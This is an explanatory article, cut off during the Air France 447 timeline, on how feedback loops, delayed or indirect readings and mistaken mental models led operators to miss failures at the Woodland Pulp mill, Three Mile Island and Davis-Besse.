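# Hidden interactions and unseen feedback loops in automated systems: why operators miss or disbelieve what their instruments show

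## Feedback loops, indirect readings and mental models

An automated system measures something, works out a response and carries it out without waiting for a person. Chemical plants, airliners, power grids and data centres run this way for most of the day. People stay responsible for them through human oversight, in which a person monitors the system and can correct or stop it. That person usually learns the system's state through instrumentation, such as sensors, displays, alarms, logs and dashboards, rather than by seeing the process directly. In a number of serious accidents, the instrumentation contained evidence of the developing failure, but the people on duty missed it, misread it or blamed a faulty instrument. Many of these accidents stemmed from a hidden interaction, which is an effect of one part of a system on another that designers or operators did not expect or cannot observe.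 A recent accident at a pulp mill involved a fairly simple hidden interaction.

### The Woodland Pulp release

On January 27, 2026, hydrogen sulfide gas escaped into a building at the Woodland Pulp mill in Baileyville, Maine, killing two employees, a 26-year-old chemical engineer and a 20-year-old chemical engineering student on a work placement. Ten others breathed the gas and survived. The fullest account is *Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release at Woodland Pulp Mill* (2026), an interim update with preliminary findings from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The board's *Accident Description* page for the mill still listed the investigation as ongoing in late July, and no final report had appeared by late November.

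The gas formed in a pipe that the mill calls the acid sewer. It is more than 1,000 feet long and carries liquid waste by gravity from the bleach plant, where the mill whitens its pulp, to a wastewater treatment plant. Much of this waste is alkaline, so the mill adds sulfuric acid to lower its pH. Some of the waste contains sulfur compounds, which give off hydrogen sulfide when mixed with acid. One of the mill's safety data sheets included the warning "Do not permit contact with acidic materials." Normally, a scrubber (a gas-cleaning unit with a fan) drew off the small amounts of gas that formed in the pipe.

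In the mid-1970s the mill had added a stretch of pipe that rises about five feet over a length of 35. Liquid backs up behind the rise and collects in more than 300 feet of pipe. For years this made little difference to the acid control, because the mill added the acid at the treatment plant, downstream of the rise. About six months before the accident, damage disabled that acid feed. Repairs took a long time, and the mill switched to a backup feed more than 1,000 feet upstream. About a month before the accident it automated the backup, so that a pH probe at the treatment plant controlled how much acid entered upstream.

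On January 26 managers decided to shut down most of the mill because the price of natural gas had jumped. Between about 12:30 and 2:30 the next morning, operators began draining the bleach plant, and alkaline waste containing sulfur ran into the sewer. The probe registered a high pH, and from about 4:00 a.m. the control added more acid. The acid reacted with the waste in the pool behind the rise, which lowered the pool's pH as intended but also produced gas. Because the shutdown had left only a small flow in the pipe, the treated liquid took a long time to get past the rise and down to the probe. Meanwhile, the probe still registered a high pH, so the control kept adding acid.

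At about 11:40 a.m. operators turned off the scrubber fan, a normal step in the shutdown. Gas then built up in the sewer and spread through the piping that connected the sewer to the scrubber and two process vessels. It escaped on the first floor through drain valves that workers had opened that morning to empty the vessels. On the second floor it escaped through a hole in a fiberglass pipe, two holes drilled for measurements in 2006 and never plugged, and a drain designed to stay open. The two who died were working near these openings, probably on an equipment-drawing project unrelated to the shutdown. The Board estimates that they were likely exposed to more than 500 parts per million of the gas, and 100 parts per million is immediately dangerous to life.

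Employees who discovered the gas closed the acid valve by hand and flushed the sewer with water, which pushed the pool over the rise. The building was clear by 3:00 p.m. The mill had no system for tracking who was inside, and no one found the two men until about 6:15.

### Loops, gain and delay

The acid control was a feedback loop, a chain of effects in which a system's output changes its own later input. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to a control-engineering textbook by Karl Åström and Richard Murray, describes the basic loop as sensing, computation and actuation. At the mill, the pH probe did the sensing. The computation compared the probe's reading with a setpoint, the value a controller is meant to maintain. The acid feed provided the actuation. The acid's effect then travelled through the pipe back to the probe, and the time this took was the loop's delay.

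Feedback loops are either balancing or reinforcing. A balancing loop counteracts a change. For example, when a room cools, the thermostat turns on the heating and the room warms again. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up sound from the loudspeaker it feeds and a faint hum becomes a howl.

Suppose each pass around a feedback loop multiplies a disturbance by a factor *g*. After *n* passes, a disturbance of initial size *d* has size *d* × *gⁿ*. With *g* = 0.5, a disturbance of 100 falls to 50, then 25, and is below 0.1 after ten passes. With *g* = 1.1, it grows slowly at first, to 110 and then 121, but reaches about 985 after 24 passes. That nearly tenfold growth takes 24 seconds if each pass takes a second, or two years if each pass takes a month.

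A disturbance shrinks with each pass if *g* is below 1 and grows if *g* is above 1, but an observer can easily fail to tell which is happening. After one pass, a disturbance of 100 becomes 95 if *g* = 0.95 and 105 if *g* = 1.05, a difference that ordinary noise in the readings could hide. After 50 passes, it is about 8 in the first system and about 1,150 in the second.

Delay alone can make a balancing loop cause trouble. Suppose a controller removes, once a minute, half of whatever excess its sensor shows. If the reading is current, an excess of 8 units shrinks to 4, 2, 1 and so on. If the reading is two minutes old and the excess was steady at 8 before the controller started, the controller removes 4 units at each of its first three corrections and ends up 4 units below the target.

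| Minute | Excess the sensor shows | True excess | True excess with fresh readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0 | −6 | 0.13 |
| 7 | −4 | −6 | 0.06 |
| 8 | −6 | −4 | 0.03 |

At minute 4 the excess is gone and the controller should stop. But the sensor still shows 8, so the controller removes another 4 units, then 2 more, leaving the system 6 units short. The system then swings back and forth and slowly settles. With the same rule but readings three minutes old, it never settles. The excess of 8 becomes a shortfall of 10, then an excess of 12, and the swings keep growing.

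Gentler corrections help. If the same controller removes a tenth of the excess each minute instead of half, it does not overshoot, even with three-minute-old readings, though it takes much longer to finish. The effect of a delay depends on how long it is compared with how fast things are changing. Systems analyst Donella Meadows makes this point in her well-known list of places to intervene in a system, where the entry for delays includes the phrase "relative to the rate of system change."

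At Woodland Pulp the delay also varied. The time liquid takes to cross a full stretch of pipe is the volume in the pipe divided by the flow, so halving the flow doubles the delay. The shutdown cut the flow on the same night that it sent alkaline waste down the sewer. For some hours acid went in but very little of its effect reached the probe, so the loop was close to what engineers call open loop, a loop with a broken connection.

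In the Board's account, a balancing loop working on stale readings was enough, without any reinforcing loop. The control adjusted acid according to pH. Hydrogen sulfide was not part of the loop, so no amount of it could have made the control stop.

### What a reading records

Some readings record a command. At the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, for example, a control-room light showed that a valve had been sent the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. Other readings record a state, as a thermometer does, or a switch that a valve touches when it shuts. Still others are calculated from other measurements, such as a car's remaining range, which the car works out from its fuel level and recent consumption.

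Indirect readings mislead people in different ways. A reading that shows what the equipment was commanded to do is wrong about its actual state whenever the equipment fails to respond. A calculated reading is wrong when one of its inputs is wrong or when conditions differ from those the formula assumes. For example, a driver who starts up a mountain road has less range than the display shows.

The mill shows that a reading of a state can still mislead. The Board reports no fault in the probe, and the liquid there did have a high pH. But the pH that mattered was in a pool on the far side of the rise, and the probe gave only an indirect reading of it, meaning that it had to be inferred. Whether a reading is indirect therefore depends on what someone uses it to find out. The probe directly measured the pH of the water arriving at the treatment plant, but its reading was a very poor guide to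 whether enough acid had already gone in.

### Mental models and unseen facts

Inferring the state of a process requires a model of it. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018), a set of MIT slides on a hazard analysis method, describes every controller, human or automatic, as acting on a "process model". This model includes the current state of the process, how that state can change and how its variables are related. Feedback keeps the model up to date. In a simple automatic controller, the model may be one number and one rule. The rule at the mill was to add more acid when the pH at the probe was high, which worked only while acid reached the probe reasonably soon.

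A human operator's version is a mental model, a working picture of what the system is doing and how it will respond. A mental-model mismatch is a difference between that picture and the system's real state or behaviour. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, another set of slides from the same school of thought, names incorrect process models as a common source of accidents. It sorts the resulting control errors into four types, none of which requires a broken part. The controller may omit a necessary command, give an unsafe one, give a safe one too early or too late, or stop too soon or carry on too long. The acid feed was an example of carrying on too long.

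Operators also tend to stop questioning their mental models. An Ohio University review of the sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984) describes how an operator facing ambiguous signs makes a tentative choice and, in doing so, forms a picture of the situation. If the first few results fit, the operator forgets that the picture was tentative. Later results that contradict it then seem mysterious, when the operator should treat them as clues that the first guess was wrong.

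The U.S. Chemical Safety Board has so far published much more about the mill's pipes than about what its operators believed that morning, so it is too early to blame a mismatch between anyone's mental model and the system. In the Board's news release *CSB Issues Woodland Pulp Investigation Update* (2026), board member Sylvia Johnson said the company knew that hydrogen sulfide could form in the sewer but lacked adequate systems to monitor or mitigate it. The chemistry was on the data sheet, but the interaction was hidden because people could not observe it.

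An operator can remain unaware of a fact about a system for three reasons. The fact is *unmeasured* if no sensor records it. It is *undisplayed* if a sensor records it but the operator isn't shown it, as when a tank temperature goes into a log file that nobody opens during the shift. It is *disbelieved* if the operator sees the reading and rejects it, like a driver who blames a faulty bulb when the oil-pressure light comes on. Disbelief can be reasonable, because bulbs and sensors do fail, and an operator who stopped the plant at every odd reading would often stop it because of a faulty sensor.

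The distinction matters mostly because the remedies differ. If a fact isn't measured, the system needs a sensor. If it is measured but not displayed, operators need a better screen or alarm, and adding sensors may make the fact harder to find. If operators see the reading but don't believe it, displaying it more prominently probably does little, and they need separate evidence that it is right.

At Woodland Pulp, instruments did not measure the important facts. The Board describes no probe in the pool behind the rise. The bleach plant had no fixed hydrogen sulfide detectors and the company did not provide personal monitors, so workers had to rely on smell to detect the gas. Most people can smell it at somewhere between 0.01 and 1.5 parts per million, far below the dangerous level, so they cannot judge how much danger they are in just by noticing the smell. Employees had been asking for monitors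 for decades, according to Estabrook (2026), in *Maine paper mill employees asked for safety monitors for decades*. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, later issued the company four willful citations, partly for exposing workers to the gas without proper alarms.

Perrow's terms "interactive complexity" and "tight coupling" describe the kind of system in which unseen facts do the most damage, though researchers dispute how much his theory explains. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines both clearly. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts of a system to affect each other in unfamiliar, unplanned or invisible sequences. At the mill, a relocated acid feed, a fan that operators switched off on schedule and holes left over from 2006 combined to create a route from a waste pipe to an occupied room. Tight coupling means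 that a disturbance in one part spreads quickly to others, with little slack or time to intervene. The mill was only partly tightly coupled. More than seven hours passed between the first automatic increase in acid and the moment the fan stopped, and someone could have closed the acid valve by hand at any point during that time. Once the fan was off, gas could reach occupied floors through existing openings, and the people there had no evacuation alarm.

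## Three Mile Island, 1979

Nobody at Woodland Pulp had an instrument to detect the gas that killed two people, but the control room at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, had a huge panel of instruments. Many of them were right on the morning of March 28, 1979, when a relief valve stuck open on the plant's second reactor, TMI-2, shortly after 4:00 a.m. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours while the crew believed that it was shut and that the reactor held too much water. About half of the core melted. Very little radioactive iodine left the site, but the reactor never ran again.

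Two official inquiries reconstructed the morning of the accident. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission published its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* in October 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, hired the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin to lead a separate inquiry, and he reported in January 1980. The two accounts agree on the main events but differ on some numbers.

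### Two loops of water

TMI-2 was a pressurized-water reactor, which has two separate loops of water. In the primary loop, pumps push water through the core, where it picks up heat, then through thin tubes inside the steam generators and back to the core. In the secondary loop, feedwater flows around the outside of those tubes and boils. The steam drives the turbine, condenses and returns as feedwater. The secondary loop therefore also cools the primary loop, so if the feedwater stops, the core loses its normal way of getting rid of heat.

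The primary water leaves the core at a little over 600°F. It stays liquid because the plant holds it at about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi), where water boils only at nearly 650°F. At 1,000 psi, water boils at about 545°F. A large enough fall in pressure can therefore turn the hot water to steam without any extra heat, and steam cools fuel rods much less effectively than water.

The pressurizer is a tall tank connected to the primary loop and designed to hold water with steam above it. The steam absorbs changes in pressure because it compresses, while water hardly does. When water fills the tank, operators say the system has gone "solid". Pressure is then hard to control and may damage the system, and the operators had been trained to avoid this.

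The crew also used the pressurizer's water level to infer how much water was in the reactor vessel, because no instrument measured this directly. The inference works if the rest of the loop is full of liquid, since any extra water must then rise into the pressurizer.

The pilot-operated relief valve, or PORV, sits on top of the pressurizer. It opens when the pressure gets too high and lets steam and water out through a pipe into a drain tank on the floor of the containment building, the thick-walled structure around the reactor. If the relief valve sticks open, the crew can close a block valve between it and the pressurizer. Leaving both valves open amounts to a loss-of-coolant accident, which is any leak from the primary loop that the normal water supply cannot make up. In such an accident, high pressure injection pumps start automatically and add about 1,000 gallons of water a minute.

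### From 4:00 to 6:18 a.m.

Shift supervisor William Zewe, foreman Fred Scheimann, and control room operators Edward Frederick and Craig Faust had to deal with the first stages of the accident. The reactor was running at 97 percent of full power. Scheimann's crew had been clearing clogged resin from a polisher, a unit that purifies the feedwater, and water had probably leaked into the compressed-air system that works the polishers' valves. At 36 seconds past 4:00, the feedwater pumps began to stop, and within seconds the turbine shut down too.

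The primary water had little to carry off its heat, so it warmed and expanded. At 2,255 psi the relief valve opened, as it should have. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the nuclear reaction. Radioactive material in the fuel went on giving off heat, at first about 6 percent of the full amount. By 13 seconds the pressure had fallen to 2,205 psi, where the relief valve should have closed, but it stayed open.

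Emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically, and an operator noted that they were running. But someone had closed two valves on their pipes, so no water reached the steam generators, which boiled dry in under two minutes. Two lights on the panel showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. Faust found and opened the valves eight minutes into the accident. The delay did not significantly affect the outcome, but it gave the crew a second problem to work on while more than 100 alarms went off. Faust later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it gave the crew no useful information.

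Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure triggered the injection pumps. The water level in the pressurizer was already rising and kept rising. About two and a half minutes later, Frederick shut one pump down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. At five and a half minutes, the water in the primary loop began to boil. The crew, still worried about the high level, started draining water through the let-down system, piping that normally removes small amounts of primary water.

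Water from the relief valve filled the drain tank, burst its safety disc at 4:15 and ran across the containment floor. Shortly after 5:00, the four big pumps that circulate the primary water began to shake violently because they were pumping steam along with water. Fearing damage, the operators turned off two pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. The pumps had been cooling the core by pushing a froth of steam and water through it. Once they stopped, the steam and water separated, and by about 6:15 the water had dropped below the top of the core. The metal tubes around the fuel grew hot enough to react with steam and produce hydrogen.

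An operator closed the block valve at 6:18 a.m., or 6:22 in the Kemeny Commission's account. This stopped the leak, but nobody replaced the missing water. The crew did not resume full injection for almost another hour, and then kept it on for only 18 minutes. Much of the core was uncovered for part of that time. The crew had corrected their belief about the valve but still believed the reactor had enough water.

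### The valve light

The relief valve's indicator light went off when power stopped flowing to the mechanism that opened the valve. This meant only that a signal to close had been sent, but the crew thought it meant the valve had closed. No instrument on the panel showed the valve's position.

The light was installed because of an earlier failure. The relief valve at TMI-2 had stuck open a year before the accident, and the Kemeny Commission found that the plant added the light afterwards. But the light could not detect the same failure if it happened again, and it may even have made diagnosis harder. Without it, the crew would have had to judge the valve's position from the drain pipe and the drain tank, which both indicated an open valve. Because the light seemed to show the position directly, they had less reason to check further.

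At Beznau, a Swiss plant where a relief valve had also stuck open, a mechanical indicator in the control room showed the valve's actual position, and the operators found the open valve in about three minutes. This suggests that the fault was easy to find when operators could see the valve's position, though one comparison between two different plants isn't enough to determine how much the TMI-2 light mattered.

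### The loop that ran through the operators

Frederick told the Kemeny Commission that the rapid rise in the pressurizer level made him think too much water was being injected and the system would soon go solid. He was applying a rule that normally works. When the primary loop gains too much water, the level rises, the operator reduces the inflow, and the level falls. This is a balancing loop with the operator as the controller.

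The rule depends on the rest of the primary loop being full of liquid. At TMI-2, once the water began to boil, a different sequence took over:

1. Water escaped through the relief valve, and the pressure dropped.
2. At the lower pressure, hot water in the reactor and its pipes turned to steam.
3. Steam takes up far more room than the water it comes from, so it pushed liquid out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer.
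4. The pressurizer level rose.
5. The crew read the high level as too much water, held injection down and drained more water off.
6. With even less water in the system, steam took up more of the reactor, and the level stayed high.

A low water level in the reactor now produced a high level in the pressurizer, the reverse of the normal relation, so the crew's usual correction made the shortage worse. The rule they were following had become part of a reinforcing loop instead of a balancing one, and nothing on the panel showed when this happened.

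The water level began rising 48 seconds into the accident, before any boiling, when the pumps were briefly adding more water than the valve let out. It rose further as the water warmed and expanded after the steam generators ran dry. Frederick cut the injection about a minute before boiling began. Steam then kept the level high, which seemed to confirm that he had been right. The feedback loop was limited because the crew could not reduce injection below zero. Most of its damage came in the first few minutes, and after that the system drained at a fairly steady rate.

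The pressurizer probably did contain about as much water as the gauge showed, even though the equipment that transmitted the level had a poor maintenance record in the six months before the accident. EG&G Idaho, a contractor that later studied whether the level measurements were valid, reported that experiments following the accident's course produced a very similar response. The crew's mistake was in what they inferred about the reactor from the reading.

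### A rough water balance

The reported flows allow a rough estimate of how quickly the reactor lost water. The stuck valve let out about 220 gallons a minute. The Kemeny Commission puts the reduced injection at less than 100 gallons a minute, and the Rogovin report puts it at perhaps 25.

By the Commission's figures, about 32,000 gallons of coolant left through the relief valve and the let-down piping in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 a minute. If the valve accounted for 220 gallons a minute, the crew was deliberately draining about 100 more through the let-down piping.

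| Injection (gallons a minute) | Net change with the valve open (220 out) | Net change with the valve open and let-down running (320 out) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, the full automatic flow | +780 | +680 |
| 100, the Kemeny Commission's upper limit | −120 | −220 |
| 25, the Rogovin figure | −195 | −295 |

The last circulating pump stopped about 96 minutes after injection was cut. At a loss of 220 to 295 gallons a minute, the system would have lost roughly 21,000 to 28,000 gallons in that time, between a fifth and a third of its water. These rates are averages, since the actual flow through the valve changed with the pressure and the mix of steam and water.

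The disputed injection figures imply different rates of water loss, but the reactor was losing water under both. At the full automatic flow, it would have gained water even with the valve open and the let-down running. This fits the Commission's finding that the core would have escaped damage, despite the stuck valve, if the crew had not cut the injection.

### Correct readings, innocent explanations

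Apart from the light and the pressurizer level, the crew had a good deal of evidence of a leak and of boiling. Most of it was available by 4:20 a.m., though some came only after the core had started to overheat.

| Correct reading | What it meant | How people took it |
|---|---|---|
| Drain pipe at up to 285°F | Hot fluid was still passing through the relief valve | The valve had opened earlier and the pipe was cooling slowly; it usually ran hot anyway |
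| Drain tank overflowing, then more than 6 feet of water in the containment sump | Water was escaping from the primary loop | Frederick did not know where the water came from, and recommended stopping the sump pumps in case it was radioactive |
| Temperature and pressure rising in the containment building | Steam was escaping into the building | The crew turned on coolers and fans |
| Neutron counts above normal | Steam had replaced some of the water around the core, so more neutrons reached the detectors | The crew did not recognize steam as the cause |
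| Temperature of water leaving the core (the "hot leg") above the top of its 620°F scale | At that pressure, only steam could be so hot | It did not persuade the crew that the core was short of water |
| Some thermocouples in the core above 2,000°F | Part of the core was uncovered and badly overheated | Others gave readings that were far too low, so staff distrusted the whole set |

The drain pipe's temperature had lost much of its value as a warning of an open relief valve before the accident began. One emergency procedure listed 200°F as the sign of an open valve, and another required the crew to close the block valve at 130°F. But the relief valve or one beside it had been leaking slightly, and the Kemeny Commission found that the pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks without anyone closing the block valve. Zewe remembered earlier readings of around 200°F and recalled one in the 230s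 on the morning of the accident, not far above what he was used to. The operators also didn't have enough information about how hot the pipe should get after the relief valve opened, so they couldn't easily tell a continuing leak from heat left by the valve's opening.

Operators could explain a full drain tank in a similar way. The relief valve had opened properly at the start, so some water in the tank was normal. Only the amount was abnormal, and to judge that, operators needed to know how long the valve had been open.

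In all these cases the crew accepted the reading and gave it an ordinary cause, but the staff did not believe the thermocouple readings. A thermocouple is a pair of joined wires whose voltage depends on temperature. The plant's computer printed question marks for readings above 700°F, so later that morning technicians measured the voltages directly with a meter. Some of the results were above 2,000°F. Others were around 200°F, impossibly low for the middle of that core, and the staff concluded that the instruments had failed.

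Some of the thermocouples had failed, and it is reasonable to trust a set of sensors less when several are plainly wrong. But an overheated core could also explain the failures, because that much heat can melt thermocouple wires and make them read falsely, and nothing obvious in a healthy core would make so many fail together. A low reading from one damaged thermocouple is also weak evidence about its neighbour's accuracy. The staff could have checked the high readings against the hot-leg temperature and the radiation alarms, which did not depend on the same wires. By then both indicated that the core was in serious trouble.

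### The supervisor who had just arrived

The Rogovin inquiry credited the discovery of the leak to Brian Mehler, a shift supervisor who arrived for the next shift at about 6:00 a.m. The people who had been there since 4:00 had seen the temperatures in the drain pipe. Mehler noticed them too, suspected the relief valve and had the block valve closed within about 20 minutes of arriving.

One plausible reason is that Zewe's explanation no longer fit by the time Mehler looked at the pipe. At 4:10 Zewe should have expected the pipe to be hot, because the valve had opened and closed. But the pipe should then have cooled, and two hours later it was still hot. Someone who had adopted the explanation early had to notice that it had stopped working, while Mehler was looking at the pipe for the first time. He also had not spent two hours acting on the belief that the valve was shut. Psychologists would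 expect acting on a belief for that long to make it harder to give up.

A newcomer's fresh view was not always enough to find the leak. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and immediately recognized that he had never seen a high pressurizer level with low pressure, but he did not find the leak. Accounts also differ on who deserves credit for finding it. Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer at the site, remembered asking by telephone at about 6:00 whether anyone had shut the block valve. Frederick testified at one point that the idea came from the arriving supervisor, and at another that the operators closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to do, which would mean that they found the leak partly by luck.

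### Davis-Besse and the warnings that went nowhere

Eighteen months earlier, another crew had faced nearly the same sequence of events. On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant near Toledo, Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. A relay was missing from the valve's control circuit. The valve received nine signals to open and close in about 40 seconds, and stuck open after one of them. Pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 psi in about 21 minutes. The pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut off the injection.

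According to Devanney, in *A Little Background*, the shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, realized about ten minutes in that water was boiling in the reactor and that the steam was pushing water into the pressurizer. He did not yet know why. At about 23 minutes he heard that pressure in the containment building was rising, concluded that steam must be leaking into it, and ordered the crew to close the block valve. Derivan had been there from the start, so unlike someone arriving late, he had to abandon the crew's first picture of the situation.

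Davis-Besse was at only 9 percent power, with fuel that had seen little use, so the fuel had much less leftover heat to remove and was not damaged. Dunn (1978), *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, is an internal memo by Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling at Babcock & Wilcox. Writing on February 9, he pointed out that the plant had gone on losing water for 20 to 30 minutes while the gauge showed a high level. At full power, he wrote, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. He recommended a strict rule for when operators could stop injection.

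Others besides Dunn saw the danger, but no new instructions reached the utilities. An NRC official warned in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure. Babcock & Wilcox received his report in April 1978, took nine months to reply and never passed the concern on to its other customers. It also did not tell its customers that relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with its reactors.

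Three Mile Island was also poorly equipped to learn from other plants. Technical analysts without a nuclear background screened incoming reports, which could then take months to reach the training department. That department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. The Kemeny Commission described the wider fault as a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised safety questions and sometimes studied them, but did not follow them through to the operators who needed the answers. Several organizations had learned of the danger at Davis-Besse, but word of it had not reached the Three Mile Island control room.

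### Operator error

Several other investigations concluded that operator error was the fundamental cause of the accident. The automatic system had responded correctly, and Three Mile Island would have been a minor incident if the operators had not overruled it. The Kemeny Commission accepted these facts and named inappropriate operator action as the major factor that turned the incident into a serious accident, but it did not think this explained very much. The training had left the crew unprepared, the procedures were confusing enough to lead them towards the wrong actions, the crew had not been taught the lessons of earlier accidents, and the control room was seriously deficient in an accident. Given those faults, the Commission was convinced that an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable".

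The 1977 incident at Davis-Besse is probably the best evidence for the Commission's view. Crews at two plants run by different utilities saw a high pressurizer level and cut the injection. When separate groups of licensed operators make the same mistake in the same circumstances, the most likely cause is something they shared, and both crews understood a high pressurizer level to mean plenty of water. Derivan, who was in charge of the Davis-Besse crew, makes this argument in Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. He grants that the Three Mile Island operators made errors, but says they made them after the plant had gone outside the conditions that anyone then understood. His role in 1977 gives him an interest in that conclusion, but the Commission, which had no such interest, reached a similar view of the training.

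The argument is less convincing about the length of the leak. The Davis-Besse crew closed the block valve after a little over 20 minutes, and the rise in containment pressure that alerted Derivan to the leak was also visible at Three Mile Island. Shared training cannot explain why one crew recovered so much sooner, but differences in their situations may. The TMI-2 crew had a misleading light, a drain pipe that had been hot for weeks and a separate problem with the feedwater, and their reactor was producing far more heat. Still, it is reasonable to think that Zewe's crew should have identified the open valve by 5:00, and nothing in their training stopped them from closing the block valve as a precaution.

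The Kemeny Commission found that management and engineering staff also had trouble analysing events, and that long delays followed even after senior people took charge. Individual incompetence is an unlikely explanation for related mistakes by so many people in different jobs. "Operator error" is a fair description of what happened to the injection pumps but a poor explanation, because other operators from the same training program would probably not have prevented the accident.

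"Eventually inevitable" describes this type of accident, not the events of that morning, and the claim has some numerical support. The Reactor Safety Study, a large federal risk study in 1974, had found that small leaks of this sort were much more likely than the large pipe breaks on which the NRC concentrated. American plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years by the time of the accident, and the Commission noted that, on the study's figures, an accident this likely should have been expected in that time. Perrow went further and made Three Mile Island the leading example of his theory that some systems are bound to have such accidents.

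### What the plant lacked

Most obviously, the plant lacked an instrument that showed whether the relief valve was open. It also lacked a gauge for the water in the reactor vessel. Such a gauge would have helped even more, since the crew could then have seen the shortage without knowing its cause.

Boiling was a slightly different problem. Unlike the mill, TMI-2 had its probes in the right places. The crew could read the pressure and temperature of the primary water, and a table of boiling points would have shown that the water was turning to steam. But no display showed the difference between the current temperature and the boiling point at the current pressure. Such a display would have warned the crew, as the difference approached zero, that the gauge they relied on was about to become misleading. The operators had a general idea of what boiling in the core involved but no specific training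 on its dangers, although the utility believed that such boiling had happened at TMI-2 a year earlier.

Other information did not reach people in a usable form. Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel. The alarm system could not separate urgent alarms from trivial ones, and a shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. The control room's designers had recognized during design that too many alarms could be dangerous, but they had not solved the problem. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. Several instruments went off scale because they were not designed to track an accident. The Kemeny Commission judged that a few fairly inexpensive improvements would have helped a great deal, and American regulators later required new instruments.

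The procedures also had gaps. The one for a stuck-open relief valve did not state that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve. Crews did not systematically check the valves at shift changes, though such a check might have caught the closed feedwater valves. No procedure contained anything like the rule Dunn had proposed 13 months earlier. He would have let operators stop high pressure injection only if the separate low-pressure pumps had been steadily supplying even more water for ten minutes, or if the system was back at its normal pressure of at least 2,200 psi with the hot-leg temperature no higher than normal. When Frederick reached for the pump controls, the pressure was far below 2,200 psi and falling. Dunn's rule would have required him to leave the pumps on, regardless of the pressurizer level or what he believed about the valve.

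## Air France 447, 2009

Dunn's rule would have let the Three Mile Island crew act safely without understanding what was wrong. By 2009, Airbus A330 pilots had a similar rule. If they lost reliable airspeed readings and judged the flight to be in danger, they were to switch off the automatic systems and set a fixed nose angle and engine thrust, which keep the aircraft flying safely whatever the speed display shows. On June 1, 2009, the crew of Air France flight 447, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, lost their airspeed readings over the Atlantic and never called for the procedure. Ice had disturbed the readings for about a minute at most. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the trouble began, killing all 228 people on board.

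Most of what is known about the flight comes from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. Search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed 23 months after the crash.

### Speed, angle of attack and stall

An airliner measures its airspeed by comparing two pressures. A Pitot probe, a small forward-facing tube, measures the pressure of the oncoming air, while other sensors measure the pressure of the surrounding air. The faster the aircraft flies, the larger the difference. The A330 has three Pitot probes feeding three separate computers, so the system can reject one bad reading. This gives little protection against ice crystals, which can block all three probes at nearly the same time. The pressure inside a blocked tube falls towards that of the surrounding air, and the calculated speed drops sharply although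 the aircraft has not slowed down. The probes are heated and usually clear within a minute or two.

The speed error also affects the displayed altitude, because the computers calculate altitude from a measurement of outside pressure that they correct using speed. In BEA's example of an A330-200 at 35,000 feet, a blockage that cuts the displayed speed from 272 knots to 97 also lowers the displayed altitude by about 300 feet.

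Angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. It differs from pitch, the angle of the nose above the horizon. An aircraft with its nose 15 degrees up, sinking along a path 25 degrees below the horizon, has an angle of attack of about 40 degrees. Lift increases with angle of attack up to a limit and then decreases, and an aircraft past that limit has stalled. To recover, the pilot lowers the nose, which loses some height. In cruise at Mach 0.8, the A330's normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the one that sets off its stall warning.

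The pilot flies the aircraft with a small sidestick, and computers convert its signals into movements of the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. Under "normal law", the computers limit the angle of attack, so the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. When the computers detect unreliable airspeed readings, they switch to an "alternate law" with fewer protections. The version active on flight 447 did not limit the angle of attack. The pilots still had a stall warning, in which a synthetic voice repeats "stall", followed by a sound like a cricket.

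### From 2:10 to 2:14 a.m.

The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02, Greenwich time. The copilot in the right-hand seat, who was flying, had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, and the copilot who had taken the captain's seat had 4,479. They were crossing a belt of tropical storms, in light turbulence, when the probes iced over.

| Time | Altitude (feet) | Pitch (nose-up) | What happened |
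|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 35,000 | About 2.5° in cruise | The autopilot disconnected and the control law changed. The flying pilot took over and pulled the nose up. |
| 2:10:16 | Climbing | Rising to 11° | The other copilot said that they had lost the speeds. |
| 2:10:36 | About 37,000 | Decreasing | The left speed display recovered and showed 223 knots. |
| 2:10:51 | About 37,500 | 7° and rising | The continuous stall warning began. The flying pilot selected full thrust and pulled the nose up again. |
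| Shortly after 2:11:06 | About 38,000, the highest point | 16° | All the speed displays agreed again, but the aircraft had slowed to about 185 knots. |
| About 2:11:45 | About 35,000 | No more than 15° | The captain had just returned. The aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute and the warning stopped. |
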